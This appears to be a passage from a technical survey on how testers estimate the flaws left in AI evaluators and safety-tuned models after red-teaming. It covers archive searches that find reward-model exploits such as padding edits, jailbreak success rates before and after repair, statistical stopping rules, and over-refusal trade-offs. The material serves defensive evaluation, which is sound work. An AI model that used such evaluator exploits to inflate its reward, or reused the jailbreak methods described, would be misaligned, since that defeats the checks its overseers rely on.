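In a grid of 25 cells with ε = 0.02, U = 0.3 and ζ = 0.05, if 20 cells are repaired, the average severity is at most 0.086 and at most 20% of cells exceed 0.02. With 24 repaired cells, these limits fall to 0.033 and 4%. But if the last unrepaired cell is the one with a severity of 0.3, the limit on the worst cell is 0.35 in both cases.

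U includes flaws that the search missed, so the tester can't determine it from the archive. The tester can rely only on these PRM scores lying between 0 and 1, which means no gain can exceed 1. Repairing 24 of 25 cells then limits the average gain to 0.059, but it puts no useful limit on the gain in the worst cell.

The average also gives every cell the same weight. If half of the outputs that the evaluator scores in deployment fall in the one unrepaired cell, the weighted average in the example could be as high as 0.185, even though 96% of the cells are repaired.

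The share ρ of cells repaired is not enough to guarantee any reduction in the severity of the worst flaw. Shihab and Afrin show this with a grid on which every cell is equally severe. Repairing all cells but one leaves the worst flaw as severe as before, so its severity does not fall to 1 − ρ of the original.

### The 576-cell test

Shihab and Afrin illustrated this on their artificial grid of 576 cells, where they knew the severity of every cell. They scaled the severities so that the worst was 1. At each budget, a program simulated a repair by setting the severity of every cell in the archive to 0.0167. The last column of the table gives the tempting formula's prediction, with the 0.0167 added.

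| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst remaining severity | Tempting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Between 500 and 1,000 evaluations, coverage rose by 27 percentage points, but the worst remaining flaw did not change. At 96% coverage, about 23 cells remained, and the worst of them had a severity of 0.616. The average severity at that point was at most 0.041, which made the grid look almost harmless despite this serious flaw.

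A result like this doesn't require bad luck. If a search misses 23 of 576 cells at random, the most severe cell it misses ranks, on average, about 24th in severity on the whole grid. Where severity rises smoothly towards a few peaks, the 24th most severe cell can still be close to a peak.

The simulated repair always worked and never made another cell worse. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic but gives no evidence that training a real model would repair a cell.

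### A worst-case bound from distances

To bound the worst flaw, the tester has to know how far any possible exploit can be from one that the audit has checked. Let r be the largest such distance. The tester also needs a limit L on how quickly the gain can change, so that two exploits at distance d differ in gain by at most L · d. If every checked example has a gain of at most ε after training, then

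worst remaining gain ≤ ε + L · r.

Any exploit lies within r of a checked example. That example gains at most ε, and moving from it to the exploit adds at most L · r, so the exploit gains at most ε + L · r. If the measured gains may be wrong by up to ν, the bound grows by ν.

Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on their PRM archive with ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46. They set the distance between two edits to 1 if the types differed, plus 0.25 for each level by which their sizes differed. Checking the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells gave the same bound of 0.48, because r stayed at 1 until the checked cells included every edit type. Checking all 25 cells lowered the bound to 0.02.

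By the same formula, far fewer cells would be enough if they were chosen better. Checking only the middle size of each edit type takes five cells and reduces r to 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.25. Checking the second and fourth sizes takes ten cells and gives a bound of 0.135. Spreading the checked examples evenly therefore gives a lower worst-case bound than checking only the most severe ones, even though a list of severe examples looks more impressive.

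Shihab and Afrin stress that none of these figures is a guarantee. Their L is the largest rate of change they observed, and the true limit may be higher. They also counted a cell as harmless if the search had found nothing in it. Finally, they measured distance between cells, so two edits in the same cell count as identical even when they belong to different problems.

Free text makes both quantities harder to control. Changing one word can change an evaluator's verdict, which would make L large. When there are many features, keeping r small takes many examples. With ten features on a scale from 0 to 1, covering every combination of values to within 0.1 on each feature takes 5¹⁰ checked examples, or about 9.8 million.

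### Estimating what remains from the rate of discovery

A tester can more easily estimate how often new kinds of flaw still turn up. Ecologists face the same problem when they have counted some of the species in a forest and want to know how many they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied ecologists' methods to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

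The simplest method is the Good–Turing estimator. If n independent samples include f₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next sample belongs to a new kind is about

f₁ / n.

A related formula, called Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds from the number found so far, S, and the number that occurred exactly twice, f₂:

S + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁² / (2 · f₂).

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 independent candidates and confirms 40 flaws of seven kinds, which occur 20, 10, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. Two kinds occurred once, so the chance that the next candidate shows a new kind is about 2/1,000, or 0.2%. Two kinds occurred twice, so the estimated total is 7 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 8 kinds, one more than the tester has found.

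Böhme tried both estimates while a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week. In this test, a "kind" is a path through the program's code. The estimated totals in the table come from applying his formula to his counts.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
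| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |

By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths. The first estimate of the total was still nearly 1,000 higher, while the second was too low. The estimate at 24 hours implied that the fuzzer had found about 98% of all paths, but it had found only about 94% of those it would reach by the end of the week. The estimates were good enough to show that progress had slowed, but not that the search was nearly complete.

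The fuzzer caused no crash all week. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the Good–Turing estimate can then serve as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because the first error would be something new.

For a small sample, the margin of error can be far larger than the estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by no more than

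1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 1,000 samples and γ = 0.05, this is about 16 percentage points, which makes an estimate of 0.2% almost meaningless as a guarantee. With a million samples, it falls to half a percentage point.

The tester also has to count candidates rather than labels. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the chance that the next input covers any new code from the expected number of new pieces of code it covers, which can be higher. If one candidate in 1,000 shows a new flaw and each such flaw gets five new labels, counting labels makes discoveries look five times as frequent as they are.

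### Deciding when to stop

Testers often check an estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks low enough. This makes an ordinary confidence limit too optimistic, because the limit is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that remains valid no matter when the tester stops.

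They use an imaginary bet. For a given value u, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after every sample by

1 + λ · (u − z),

where z is 1 if the sample shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. As long as the true chance of a new failure is u or higher, the gambler can't expect a profit, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. Once it does reach 20, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below u.

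With u = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, the capital grows by 0.5% per sample and reaches 20 after 601 samples without a new failure. Each new failure roughly halves the capital, and making up the loss takes about 137 more samples. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so the tester doesn't have to choose a single bet size or starting time.

Li and colleagues tested it on recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. When every label was correct, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. A version that used automatic labels and checked only some of them needed 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. The number of sessions needed also depends on how finely the tester sorts failures. With fewer, broader kinds, new ones would have stopped appearing sooner.

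### Why archive searches break these estimates

The basic estimates assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, which MAP-Elites does not provide. When it finds a new kind of flaw, it stores the example and mutates it, and the offspring often show the same flaw. That kind then no longer counts as seen only once, so the estimated chance of a discovery falls, even though the offspring give no information about the rest of the space.

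New elites also give the search new starting points, so flaws that were out of reach can become easier to find. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) identifies this as the main difficulty for estimates in adaptive testing and proposes new estimators to address it. In the earlier test of the image library, Böhme predicted after ten minutes that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15. It covered 83.3%, a jump that he attributes to adaptive sampling.

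Li and colleagues can correct for deliberate oversampling if the tester knows how likely each type of task is in testing and in real use. If a type of task is ten times as common in testing as in real use, a new failure on it counts as one tenth of a failure. Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for the offspring of an archive search.

A tester can avoid the problem by finishing the archive search first and then drawing an independent sample. A flaw in that sample counts as new only if the archive contains no example of its kind. In the simple version of the bet above, 601 samples with no new kind of flaw would support a limit of 1%.

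This limit applies to ordinary outputs. It matters less for a reward model used in training than for a safety filter, because training can make a rare output common if the reward model overrates it.

### Training on the archive and attacking again

The usual repair is to train on the archived flaws and then run a new search from fresh starting candidates, since similar flaws may survive the training.

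Samvelyan and colleagues used archives to repair a target model, Llama 2-chat 7B. They built 15 archives with a total of 1,500 prompts and used 12 for training and three for testing. A larger model wrote safe refusals to the training prompts, and they fine-tuned the target model on these refusals.

| Attack success rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
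| The same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| New search, 2,000 iterations | 92% | 39% |

The held-out prompts came from searches against the original model, so they probably used much the same tricks as the training prompts. The new search could adapt to the repaired model, and it filled about 39 of 100 cells with successful attacks. The 0.3% alone would have made the problem look practically solved.

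The training reduced the model's general ability only slightly. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 22.4% to 21.9%, and a reward model's rating of its helpfulness fell from 0.518 to 0.513. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and training to make the model more robust, but they report only one round.

### Repairing the process reward model

Shihab and Afrin repaired the evaluator itself. For each archived exploit, with an original solution x and an edited solution x′, their training penalty is

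max(0, S(x′) − S(x) + m).

If the original scores 0.70, the edited version scores 0.80 and the margin m is 0.10, the penalty is 0.20. The penalty is zero when the edited version scores at least 0.10 below the original. A second term keeps the scores of ordinary solutions close to their old values, because training might otherwise reduce the penalty by changing scores that were already right.

They collected 20 exploits from 53 problems, trained the PRM on those exploits for 60 steps, and then attacked it on the other 54 problems with the same budget as before the repair. The table gives the range over three training runs.

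| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems with an exploit | 0.148 | 0.037–0.074 |
| Largest gain | 0.333 | 0.177–0.212 |
| Chance that a correct solution outscores a corrupted one | 0.884 | 0.915–0.935 |
| Average squared error of the score (Brier score) | 0.342 | 0.365–0.385 |

The number of problems with exploits fell from eight to between two and four, but the worst remaining exploit was still more than half as severe as the original worst. The PRM also became better at ranking solutions, but worse at estimating the probability that a solution is correct, because its scores rose for both correct and corrupted solutions. The worse estimates do little harm when a program picks the best of several answers, but they would let more wrong answers through a filter with a fixed cut-off.

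An earlier repair, which used a simpler penalty and no term for ordinary solutions, looked more successful. The number of exploits fell from 44 to one, and when the new attack used only problems kept out of training, it found one exploit with a gain of 0.0092. The two experiments differ in both training and testing, so it is unclear whether the earlier repair was better or the single new attack used to test it was weaker.

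### Whether an archive makes better training data

Shihab and Afrin also trained the PRM on exploits found by random edits, on exploits found by trying every cell, and on a set of only the strongest attacks. Each of these alternatives used 13 examples, compared with the archive's 20, and worked at least as well, leaving two of 54 problems with an exploit. Training only on ordinary solutions changed nothing, so the benefit came from training on exploits, regardless of which search found them.

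However, this is weak evidence about the value of diversity, because all 20 exploits in the archive were padding edits. The same lesson could be learned from a few examples found by any method. A fair test would need an evaluator with several unrelated flaws, including some that a search for the highest score tends to miss.

The experiments also don't show whether a repair extends to new kinds of exploit. Shihab and Afrin planned to keep one edit type out of training, but every exploit they had found belonged to that type, which left nothing to train on. They also tried new wordings of the known edits, but these fooled the original PRM on only two of 54 problems, so the repair had little to improve.

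### Repairing a reward model before the model it trains

In *ARES*, Liang and colleagues first trained the reward model on cases where it had rewarded harmful responses, then used the repaired reward model to train the language model. The reverse order would have trained the language model with a reward model that still rewarded some harmful responses.

For comparison, they applied the same two stages to a general safety dataset of about 10,800 examples, more than twice the 4,000 failures from their own search. StrongReject and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests, and XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless ones.

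| | Starting model | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses on StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe responses on HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused on XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Repairing only the language model and keeping the original reward model gave safe shares of 94% and 86%. This suggests that repairing the reward model helped, although the version that repaired only the language model used 3,000 attacks instead of 4,000. Attacks from Ferret, which does use an archive, gave 90% and 82% under the same conditions. Data from a version of ARES that chose all attack parts with equal probability led to 91% and 88% after both stages, so favouring parts that had worked before produced better training data.

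Safety also traded off against usefulness. Without the examples meant to prevent needless refusals, the share of safe responses on StrongReject rose to 99%, but the model refused 19% of the harmless requests.

A second search on the repaired system exposed a failure in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. Both figures count failures of the language model and the reward model together. The 39% that remained after Rainbow Teaming's repair is the share of cells with a successful prompt after hundreds of attempts per cell, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.3%. If every attempt had an independent 4.3% chance of success, 320 attempts on a cell would almost certainly produce at least one success.
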